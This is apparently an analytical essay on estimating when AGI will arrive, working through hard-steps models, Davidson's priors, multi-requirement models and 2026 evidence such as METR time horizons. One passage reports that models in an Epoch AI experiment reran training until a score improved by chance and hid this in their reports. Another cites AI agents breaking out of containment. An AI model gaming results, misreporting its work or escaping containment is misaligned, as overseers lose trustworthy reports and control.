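Earlier work assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose a list of evolutionary transitions and estimated the expected time for each. Their full list is the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, including all animals and plants), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence.

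They gave the average waiting time for each transition a log-uniform prior, from a few minutes (roughly how quickly bacteria can divide) to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated on the dates of the transitions. To correct for the selection effect, they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the transitions would happen before Earth became uninhabitable.

With this correction, the ratio of the two probabilities approaches n!/Tⁿ instead of zero as the average waiting times grow, because both probabilities shrink at the same rate. The dates can therefore rule out very short waiting times, under which the transitions would have happened sooner, but not extremely long ones.

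The table shows the model's probabilities for different values of the chance that a planet like Earth completes the listed transitions in time. These probabilities assume that life could have begun as early as 4.2 billion years ago and did begin 3.8 billion years ago.

| Transitions included | Chance above 1%, before the dates | Chance above 1%, after the dates | Chance above 1 in 10¹², after the dates |
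|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life and eukaryotes | 42% | 4.1% | 27% |
| Life, eukaryotes and intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 6% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

With three transitions, the probability that fewer than one planet in a trillion would succeed is about 94%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that we may be the only civilisation in the observable universe.

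The result depends heavily on the prior's upper limit. Waiting times between a billion years and 10¹⁹ years span ten orders of magnitude, and the dates are consistent with nearly all of that range. Only the shortest waiting times give a planet a reasonable chance of evolving intelligent life. In the three-transition model, the upper limit would have to be as low as 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability that intelligent life evolves on more than one in ten Earth-like planets. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a low limit would be unreasonable.

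Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend long waiting times by pointing to how many combinations a random search might have to try. If a transition needs N independent features, each either present or absent, a random search has about a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of finding the right set. A chain of 300 amino acids, for example, could fold into more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes. Real proteins fold within seconds because evolution has selected ones that do, but there was no evolution before life began, so extremely long waits are plausible for the origin of life. The case is weaker for intelligence, since natural selection can favor partial progress. They suggest that language may have needed a lucky combination of genes that were useless separately, but they acknowledge that other researchers think language evolved gradually, as eyes did.

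Using SIA to account for the selection effect would reverse the result, because the same model would then strongly favour waiting times short enough for intelligent life to arise reliably. A second independent case of one of the transitions would also rule out extremely long waits for that transition, as would evidence that life began within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable.

Red dwarfs are small stars that last about a trillion years. If their planets stay habitable 200 times as long as Earth, the hard-steps model's Tⁿ formula makes intelligence 40,000 times as likely there with two hard steps, and over a billion times as likely with four. But we orbit a different kind of star, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life. Finding that planets around red dwarfs are well suited to intelligent life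 would be strong evidence against the model.

### Were there any hard steps?

Carter proposed hard steps because he could not think of anything that would have delayed our arrival if intelligence were easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues, who include two geobiologists, reply that Earth's environment could have delayed it.

Humans need an atmosphere with at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, judging by the highest permanent settlements. Oxygen probably did not reach that level reliably until about 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history. Eukaryotes and animals need less oxygen, but they probably could not have evolved until the atmosphere first had a lasting supply, more than 2 billion years ago. On this account, each major transition happened reasonably soon after conditions allowed it, and humans evolved late because the conditions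 they needed were among the last to appear.

They also explain why some transitions seem to have happened only once, which other researchers had taken as evidence that they were improbable. A transition may have happened several times, but all but one of the resulting lineages died out and left no trace. Or the first lineage to succeed may have stopped others from following. For example, early life may have eaten or outcompeted any life that arose later, and the oxygen that life released eventually destroyed the chemical conditions in which it had begun.

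The oxygen explanation does not entirely remove Carter's coincidence. If the atmosphere took 4 billion years to become breathable for purely geological reasons, we can still ask why that period was so close to the time the Sun allows for life. Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen may build up much faster on some planets and too slowly on others, but nobody knows which is typical. They also admit that the rise of oxygen might have been improbable, in which case the hard steps would be geological instead of biological.

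Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of this idea by assuming that land vertebrates had to wait for high oxygen levels, and that intelligence had to wait for land vertebrates. Both transitions then look much faster. But with the same wide prior, they still found a probability of over 60% that fewer than one planet in a trillion would produce intelligence. An environmental delay removes a reason to believe in hard steps, but because of the selection effect, the dates still can't rule them out.

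*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, a defence of Carter's approach, accepts that slow environmental change could explain our late arrival. It favours hard steps partly because they also explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the model, not disproved it. If they are right, telescopes should find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many sufficiently old Earth-like planets, whereas such atmospheres should be rare if the origin of life or of oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step.

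### What engineers can skip

Intelligent life could be extremely rare for reasons that don't matter to engineers. In the table above, success is almost as unlikely when the only hard steps are the origins of life and eukaryotes as when they are the origins of life and intelligence. Someone building an AI doesn't need to invent cells or sexual reproduction, and can use electricity without evolving a metabolism. Of the five hard steps that Mills and colleagues found most often in the literature, only the appearance of *Homo sapiens* is mainly about cognition.

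Even if that last step was hard for evolution, it may be easier for engineers. Natural selection favoured intelligence only when the benefits outweighed drawbacks such as a brain that uses more energy and a longer childhood, and much of it drove other changes, such as those in parasites and the immune systems that fight them. Engineers can reward intelligence directly and change their approach when they get stuck. Shulman and Bostrom thought that such advantages might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to choose among these figures. Engineers can also study a working brain.

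These advantages would help less if workable designs for intelligence were so rare that evolution found one only by extraordinary luck. Engineers who understood the brain could copy its design without repeating the search, but those relying on their own search might need similar luck. The history of life provides little evidence about whether engineers can understand or rediscover the design. Shulman and Bostrom likewise say that the step from "not hard for evolution" to "not extremely hard for engineers" needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument.

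If Mills and colleagues are right, our late arrival is not evidence that intelligence is hard to produce. Animals went from the first reliably breathable atmosphere to human brains in about 400 million years, and the wait for oxygen would not apply to computers. This would remove Carter's argument for pessimism, but it doesn't show that most planets with enough oxygen produce intelligence, because we would see one success on our own planet however rare intelligence is.

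All this makes 10⁴¹ operations a less secure upper estimate than it first appears. The 50% chance in Davidson's evolutionary anchor allows for the possibility that Earth was lucky, but the 80% in his log-uniform prior leaves much less room for it. A forecaster who follows SSA cannot justify the 80% by evolution's success alone, and would also have to rely on the advantages engineers have over natural selection.

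## What changes if AGI needs several breakthroughs?

We know that every step needed for intelligence to evolve happened on Earth. For AGI, we know only that the necessary breakthroughs had not all happened by a certain date, so there could be one left or dozens.

Because of this difference, the hard-steps results don't apply directly to research. On planets that produce observers, a hard step and a far harder one take about equally long on average, because the calculation leaves out planets where the steps weren't finished in time. People can ask about AGI's arrival before it exists, so no similar selection applies. The breakthrough with the longest expected wait is therefore probably the one still missing. Suppose AGI needs two breakthroughs in a fixed order, with average waits of 10 and 1,000 years. After 70 years without AGI, we can be 99.9% sure that the easier one has happened, and the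 yearly chance of AGI is about 0.1%, which depends almost entirely on the harder one.

### Two steps with known odds

Two forecasters expect AGI to take 100 years on average. One thinks it needs a single breakthrough, which has a 1% chance each year. The other thinks it needs two breakthroughs in sequence, each with a 2% chance per year once work on it can begin, so each takes 50 years on average.

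For the one-step forecaster, the hazard rate is always 1%. For the two-step forecaster, it depends on how likely it is that only one step remains. After t years, the chance that neither step has happened is e^(−t/50), and the chance that exactly one has happened is (t/50) × e^(−t/50). AGI has not arrived in either case, so we divide the second figure by the sum of the two:

P(one step remains | no AGI after t years) = (t/50) / (1 + t/50)

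The hazard rate is 2% multiplied by the chance that only one step remains. After 5 years that chance is 9%, so the hazard rate is 0.18%. After 50 years the hazard rate reaches 1%, the same as for the one-step forecaster. After 70 years the chance is 58% and the hazard rate is 1.17%. The hazard rate can never exceed 2%, because that is the rate for the last step alone.

The two-step forecaster becomes more hopeful after 70 years of failure because 70 years is long compared with the average wait for each step. If each step took 1,000 years on average, the chance that only one step remained after 70 years without AGI would be just 6.5%, and the yearly chance of AGI would be less than 1 in 10,000.

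### Why the chance rises and then falls

Nobody knows the odds for each step. Suppose a third forecaster also thinks AGI needs two steps in sequence, but considers it equally likely that each takes 50 years on average or that each takes 500.

| Years without AGI | Hazard rate, one 100-year step | Hazard rate, two 50-year steps | Belief that the steps take 50 years, for the unsure forecaster | Hazard rate for the unsure forecaster |
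|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 0.18% | 50% | 0.09% |
| 30 | 1% | 0.75% | 47% | 0.36% |
| 70 | 1% | 1.17% | 37% | 0.45% |
| 200 | 1% | 1.60% | 9% | 0.19% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.71% | 2% | 0.11% |

In the early decades, the unsure forecaster learns little about difficulty, because AGI would rarely arrive that soon even with 50-year steps. Meanwhile, the chance that one step has already happened grows, so the hazard rate rises until it peaks at around 70 years. It then falls, because the continued absence of AGI makes 50-year steps less and less likely, and this outweighs any further increase in the chance that one step is done.

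With only these two possibilities, the hazard rate would eventually rise again, toward 0.2% a year, the rate for a single 500-year step. If the prior also includes steps of 5,000 years, 50,000 years and so on, the hazard rate keeps falling.

### Davidson's model with several requirements

Many definitions of AGI are lists of tasks or abilities. One might require automating driving, teaching and consulting, while another might require human-level vision, language, planning and social skills. Davidson compares forecasting this kind of AGI to forecasting that by 2036 physicists will have a unified theory, someone will have set foot on Mars and builders will have finished a tower over a kilometre tall. These goals are largely unrelated, so we would estimate the probability of each and multiply them.

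His conjunctive model does the same for AGI. Each requirement gets its own first-success model, and the requirements can be met in any order. All of them share the same start date and first-trial probability, 1/N. With one virtual success and k requirements, the chance of AGI within m years is

(m / (N − 1 + m))^k

A starting probability of 1/300 gives a single requirement a 25% chance of being met within a century. The chance of meeting two such requirements would be only 6%. Davidson avoids this drop by raising the starting probability for each requirement until the chance of AGI within 100 years is 25% again. He does this because the 25% already allows for AGI needing several achievements. The past technologies he compared AGI with probably needed several too, and he chose a low estimate partly because AGI seemed especially demanding. Reducing the 25% again would count the same consideration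 twice. Someone whose 100-year estimate did not allow for several achievements would need to lower it before adjusting the starting probabilities to match.

| Requirements | First-trial probability for each | AGI in the first 16 years, judged in 1956 | AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 1/100 | 1.9% | 5.4% |
| 100 | About 1/2.4 | 0.02% | 6.9% |

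More requirements make early success much less likely. Since the 100-year chance is fixed, the probability taken from the early years moves to later ones, including 2021 to 2036. The same happens with other starting points. The forecasts for 2036 are 1.5%, 2.1% and 2.9% if the one-requirement model starts at 1/1000, and 12%, 14% and 15% if it starts at 1/50.

A longer list of requirements raises the forecast because the forecaster knows only that at least one requirement was unmet at the end of 2020. With two requirements, there is a 56% chance that one remains and a 44% chance that both do. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% if one remains and 0.8% if both do. The weighted average is about 5.3%, close to Davidson's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which only one requirement remains. With 100 requirements, the forecaster would expect only two or three to remain.

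Davidson also simulated a sequential model, in which each step has its own unknown difficulty and at most one can happen per year. This keeps the chance of AGI low for longer and raises it more afterwards. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI overtakes the one-step model's after about 50 years. The two models then stay fairly close, again because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps are left.

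That agreement depends on fixing the 100-year chance. If a forecaster instead starts from the one-requirement model at 1/1000, fixes its chance of AGI within 500 years, and spreads that chance over 100 requirements, the formula gives only about a 0.1% chance of AGI by 2036. But this forecaster would also have started with less than a 0.5% chance of AGI within the first 100 years. Davidson gives that view some weight but thinks being confident in it is unreasonable.

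### When we know that several remain

The forecast changes a lot if we know how many requirements are left. In an appendix, Davidson supposes that attempts to meet each remaining requirement began in 1956, with Laplace's probability of one half for the first trial, and had failed 64 times by the end of 2020.

| Independent requirements known to remain | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2060 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
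| 1 | 20% | 38% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 15% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.5% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 2.1% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.8% | 8% |

Each requirement has a 16/81 chance of being met by 2036, and the table multiplies these chances together. The same method gives the figures for 2060. With three requirements remaining, even the very optimistic Laplace forecaster gives AGI less than a 1% chance by 2036. The longer forecasts fall much less, because a century leaves time to meet several difficult requirements.

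These results would be the same if there had been 1,000 requirements in 1956 and researchers had since met 997 of them. Most people would take those successes as a sign that the last three would probably be met too. The model excludes this inference because it assumes the requirements are independent, so learning how hard one was gives no information about the others. Davidson calls this assumption fairly unrealistic and says the example shows how aggressive it is.

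Suppose AGI needs two breakthroughs in sequence, and each has a yearly chance of success of either 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, with equal probability. The first breakthrough comes in year five. If the difficulties are independent, our estimate of the yearly chance for the second is still about 5%. But if both breakthroughs are equally difficult, the early success makes it 98.5% likely that the chance is 1 in 10, and our estimate for the second nearly doubles to 9.9%.

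Shared difficulty can also lower a forecast. If there were only ever three requirements, all equally difficult and all still unmet after 64 years, we would have 192 failures as evidence about a single unknown chance of success. The forecast for 2036 would be 0.2% instead of 0.8%. A forecast can rise if we have seen related problems solved, or if one discovery might meet several requirements at once. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the three problems are really one, the forecast rises from 0.8% to 2.7%.

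The forecast can be low even if researchers have worked on each problem for far less than 64 years. Davidson suggests it might be more plausible that several requirements remain and that researchers have worked on them for only about five years. He didn't model this case, but it is easy to calculate with the formula. If two requirements each had a 1/100 chance of being met in the first year of work, and neither has been met after five years, the chance that both are met within the next sixteen years is 1.8%.

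### Multiplying ten steps

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. It lists ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Category | Steps and their probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
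| Software | Algorithms for AGI (60%); a way for AGI to learn faster than humans (40%) | 24% |
| Hardware | Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human (16%); cheap, capable robots (60%); a massive increase in chip and power production (46%) | 4.4% |
| Society | No derailment by regulation (70%), by delays that AI itself causes (90%), by war (70%), by pandemics (90%) or by severe depressions (95%) | 38% |

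Multiplying all ten gives 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the probability at between about 10% and 45%.

Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The contest asked about AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI already working at scale throughout the economy. That is harder to achieve than Davidson's AGI, which covers only cognitive tasks and doesn't have to be widely used. Davidson's AGI would not need robots, for example, and dropping that step raises the product to 0.7%.

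Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". An average of 58% per step produces their result, and an overall probability of 10% would require an average of 79%. They ask whether they overlooked other routes to AGI, or gave probabilities that did not fully assume success at the earlier steps, and conclude that they did neither.

To the objection that AGI could arrive by other routes, they reply that their steps are generic and do not assume any particular algorithm. The only technical claim they firmly commit to is that AGI by 2043 would run on transistors made in expensive factories. This reply works well for the steps about chips, but less well for the one about learning speed. If the algorithms arrived in 2030, AI systems could spend ten years learning at a human pace and still be ready by 2043, especially since copies can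 share what one of them learns. Faster learning is necessary only if the algorithms come late. They also count the ways a war could delay AGI, but not the possibility that governments at war would spend more on it.

Critics also objected that the steps are correlated. When success at one step makes success at the others more likely, multiplying separate estimates usually gives too low an answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they took this into account. For instance, they assumed that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's, and without that assumption their 46% would have been much lower. They also assumed that progress toward AGI would make regulation, war and engineered pandemics more likely. Their method is therefore mathematically sound, but it requires people to imagine a world in which several unprecedented things have already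 happened, which is hard. Their estimate for depressions, for example, starts from a historical rate of one every 200 years, but an economy in which AI was about to do most human work might have very different odds.

A deeper objection is that some of the steps are factors that can make up for one another, rather than separate events that must each happen. For example, very efficient software could make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose a project depends on the sum of five independent factors, each equally likely to help or hinder by similar amounts. The sum will be favourable about half the time, but all five factors will be favourable only one time in 32.

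Disagreement about how much computation the brain performs can change the product by a factor of thirteen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and that the computers of 2023 were about 100,000 times less efficient. Davidson uses an estimate of 10¹⁵, which would close that whole gap. A reader who accepts the lower figure and considers affordable running costs almost certain would raise the product from 0.4% to 2.5%. Cheaper AGI would also need fewer chips, and if the chip and power step became certain as well, the product would be 5.4%.

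Since 2023, there has been most progress on the software steps. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the test's levels, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). This is direct evidence of fast learning in small digital environments, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were worried about skills that people learn over years from feedback in the real world. The results are also little evidence about robots, regulation or war. Chip production has grown too. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would increase about a hundredfold in five years.

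If we treated both software steps as certain and kept the other probabilities the same, the product would rise only to 1.7%. But some of those probabilities should rise too, because if the algorithms arrive well before 2043, there is time to recover from a war or a depression, and each is less likely to push AGI past the deadline.

### How many breakthroughs remain?

Some prominent people in the industry think no breakthroughs are left. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or named a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since slipped.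 Someone using a looser definition will count fewer remaining steps. Under Davidson's stricter definition, Astra's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, suggests that some requirements remain unmet.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AGI needed one or two more breakthroughs, according to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview. TechDefused, a technology site, lists the areas he had in mind as continual learning, persistent memory and long-term reasoning. He still expected today's kind of large model to remain at the core of any AGI. By October he had shortened his forecast from 3–5 years to 2–3 years and said he saw difficult obstacles but no insurmountable ones, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview.

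Many researchers have also doubted that existing methods are enough. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey by AAAI, an association of AI researchers. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This implies that most of them thought AGI would need at least one more breakthrough, but the survey doesn't show how many they expected or how long those would take. It also predates any results from 2026.

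François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, went further in 2024, saying that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years by drawing so much of the field into language models (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). If Chollet was right, much of the recent growth in research and computing power did not count as attempts at the missing breakthroughs. AGI would then be more distant than that growth suggests, but the lack of success would also be weaker evidence of how hard the breakthroughs are. Later results on Chollet's own test weaken the case that language models were a detour, although ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, warns that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI.

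A missing breakthrough may also have substitutes. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) describes four ways AI might progress from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technological paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves itself. The essay is about the period after AGI, but the same routes could matter before it. For example, better coordination among agents might make up for a weakness in long-term reasoning. Davidson's models with several requirements don't include alternative routes, which he left to future work.

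Hassabis's number and dates imply that he expects breakthroughs to come very quickly. If two breakthroughs still had to happen, one after the other, and AGI had an even chance of arriving within two and a half years, each would take about a year and a half on average. The table shows how the chance of AGI within ten years depends on the number of steps and the average wait for each, assuming that the steps come in sequence and the average waits are known.

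| Average wait for each breakthrough | One remains | Two remain | Three remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 10 years | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 50 years | 18% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

If breakthroughs take two years each on average, the chance of AGI by 2036 depends little on whether one or three remain. But each additional breakthrough cuts that chance by a factor of ten or more if they take 50 years each. Two people can therefore agree that AGI needs two more breakthroughs and still disagree sharply about whether it will arrive by 2036.

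## How should visible progress change these priors?

Hassabis's estimate that one or two breakthroughs remain draws on evidence of visible progress, which first-success models exclude by design. A forecaster who used such a model to predict the first Moon landing would have counted 1968 as another failed year, even though Apollo 8 carried three astronauts around the Moon that December and Apollo 11 landed seven months later.

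### When to stop counting failures

Davidson says the framework is not useful when we can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, has grown at a fairly steady rate for decades. We can predict when it will pass some threshold by extending the trend, and counting the years in which chips fell short adds nothing. The framework is meant for projects whose difficulty is deeply uncertain and for which we know of no likely duration or latest possible date.

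In 2021, Davidson thought the state of the technology might justify ruling out AGI for the next five years. The simplest way to include that judgement was to count in advance 2021 to 2025 as failures, which produced the drop from 8.0% to 4.6% mentioned earlier. Those years passed without AGI. But this method can only lower the forecast for a fixed date, while evidence of progress can also raise it.

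Davidson lists evidence for both higher and lower probabilities of AGI. AI systems in 2021 were far from being able to run a company or conduct scientific research, which made AGI within the next few years less likely. Surveys of experts and Cotra's estimates of the computing power required gave higher probabilities than his own. Economic history was ambiguous, because American growth had been steady for 150 years but some models of world output predicted a sharp acceleration this century.

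Even the isolated forecaster sees some evidence of progress. Companies hire more researchers and buy more computers partly because earlier work went well, so fast growth in these inputs is a sign of progress. Davidson admits that his models don't represent this. The models do raise the forecast when inputs grow, so a forecaster who then adds the evidence of progress may count some of it twice.

### How strong does the evidence have to be?

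Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if AGI arrives by 2036 / probability of the evidence if it does not)

An 8% forecast that AGI will arrive by 2036 corresponds to odds of 8 to 92. Raising it to 50%, or even odds, requires evidence that is 92/8, or 11.5, times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Davidson's central estimate falls to about 5% if 2026 ends without AGI, and raising that to 50% requires evidence that is 19 times as likely.

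| Forecast before the evidence | Strength needed to reach 10% | Strength needed to reach 50% | Strength needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 891 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 19 | 171 |
| 8% | 1.3 | 11.5 | 104 |
| 18% | Already above 10% | 4.6 | 41 |

Whether the evidence since 2020 is that strong depends on how surprising today's AI systems would be if AGI were not coming by 2036. That in turn depends on when, if ever, AGI would come instead. Davidson's central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. After six more years without AGI, they fall to roughly 5%, 10% and 17%, which leaves 83% for after 2100 or never.

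Suppose the chance that systems as capable as those of 2026 would exist by now is 50% if AGI arrives by 2036, 25% if it arrives between 2037 and 2060, and 10% if it arrives between 2061 and 2100. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the judgement that matters most, which is how much more likely such systems would be by now if AGI arrives sooner rather than later.

| Chance of such systems by now if AGI comes after 2100 or never | Strength of the evidence | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2060 |
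|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 20% | 29% |
| 5% | 8 | 29% | 44% |
| 1% | 17 | 47% | 71% |

A forecaster who thinks present systems would be almost impossible if AGI were centuries away should move from 5% to nearly 50%. One who would find them less surprising in that case should move to 20% or 30%. The history of chess is a reason to be less surprised. Chess once looked like a test of general intelligence, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with methods that were useful for little else. Today's systems are much harder to dismiss this way, because the same models write software, prove theorems and operate computers.

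Even if we ruled out every date after 2100, the forecast for 2036 in this example would rise only to about 60%. To raise it much further, we would need evidence that distinguishes AGI in ten years from AGI in thirty. Impressive results help less, because we might well see them in either case.

Multiplying the strengths of results that share a cause can also exaggerate the evidence. Two independent results that are each four times as likely if AGI is near are together 16 times as likely. But recent gains in programming and mathematics both relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. Once we know this method works well in one field, success in the other is less surprising, so the combined factor is below 16.

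### Tasks that take longer and longer

AI's closest equivalent to a transistor count is the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, which evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

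At that rate, models would complete tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours) by autumn 2028, and tasks that take a 40-year career (80,000 hours) by spring 2030. Making the tasks 40 times longer delays the date by only 19 months, so it might seem not to matter exactly what task length corresponds to AGI.

The growth rate seems reliable for the tasks METR uses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current rate that is only about four months of progress.

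The scale is less solid. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending the length of tasks AI can do from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like those of the Celsius scale. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. Davidson's test requires knowing what fraction of the distance to AGI has been covered, and we can't calculate that without equal units.

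The tasks also leave out much of what people do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. If both horizons grew at the same rate, the 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only 18 months. But Naam finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolated one. If that continues, the gap will widen, and a date based on METR's trend could be wrong by many years.

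Progress has been fastest where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly concern programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

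Forecasters who follow these trends closely have erred in both directions. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too low. METR reported 27 hours in November, close to the original forecast, although it had changed the tasks in the meantime.

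### How much does the remaining gap count against AGI?

An AGI would have to be able to do AI research, so some of the most direct evidence comes from having AI systems try it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen.

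OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much its own method slowed training, apparently by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports hid or played this down. Two newer models did not fully match the published method, even though they had probably seen it in training. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast.

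This result should change forecasts for 2027 much more than forecasts for 2036. If AGI were going to arrive in 2033, we would still expect AI systems in 2026 to fail a test like this. Suppose the chance of failure was 90% if AGI arrives by 2036 and 99% if it doesn't. The result should then lower a forecast only slightly, from 50% to 48%. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, the chance of failure might have been only 50%, and the same calculation lowers a forecast from 50% to 34%.

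Other work at Epoch AI shows a smaller gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems some of Epoch's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards Epoch applies to people. The best two models averaged 65%. In a smaller attempt in February, AI had failed every task, and the researcher who ran it expected that to change by the end of the decade.

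The most important evidence may not be public. METR spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can give some weight to METR's judgement, but they can't check how much the evidence favours AGI soon over AGI later.

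### Does "failure" still describe 2026?

A yes-or-no milestone suits an invention that either works or doesn't, like the first atom bomb. But AI systems have acquired abilities one at a time, and some people in the industry say that AGI is already here. Under Davidson's stricter definition, 2026 still looks like a failed trial. Even Patel, who expects superintelligence within a few years, writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that it is "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

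The definition of transformative AI can affect a forecast more than everything else in the model. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that existing systems already meet a looser definition, and otherwise gives a 5% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036. The forecast is then 10% + 0.9 × 5%, or 14.5%, and 10 of those 14.5 percentage points come from uncertainty about what counts as transformative AI.

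The model also treats all failures alike. The year 2026 adds as much to the count of failures as 1966, when no computer could hold a conversation on an unfamiliar subject. A forecaster who knows only that transformative AI has not arrived has to lower the estimated chance of success slightly after both years, while one who also knows what current systems can do would probably raise it after 2026.

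The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to people who keep redefining what would impress them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that two signs should cause alarm: AI agents breaking out of containment, and AI solving the most famous open problems in mathematics. Both have now happened, and Aaronson is tired of people saying that nobody ever doubted they would.

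In Bayesian terms, someone who named a warning sign in advance was saying that the sign would be much more likely to appear if powerful AI was near. Dropping the sign once it appears means refusing to update. Reconsidering can be justified if the way AI achieved the result shows that it needed less general ability than people had assumed, as happened with chess. But a forecaster who finds such a reason every time will never update on progress.

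One way around the dispute is to forecast a quantity instead of an event. Davidson's later work, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), does this by modelling how long AI would take to go from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Partial success then counts as progress along a scale, though someone still has to decide how to weight the tasks.

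### The burden of proof

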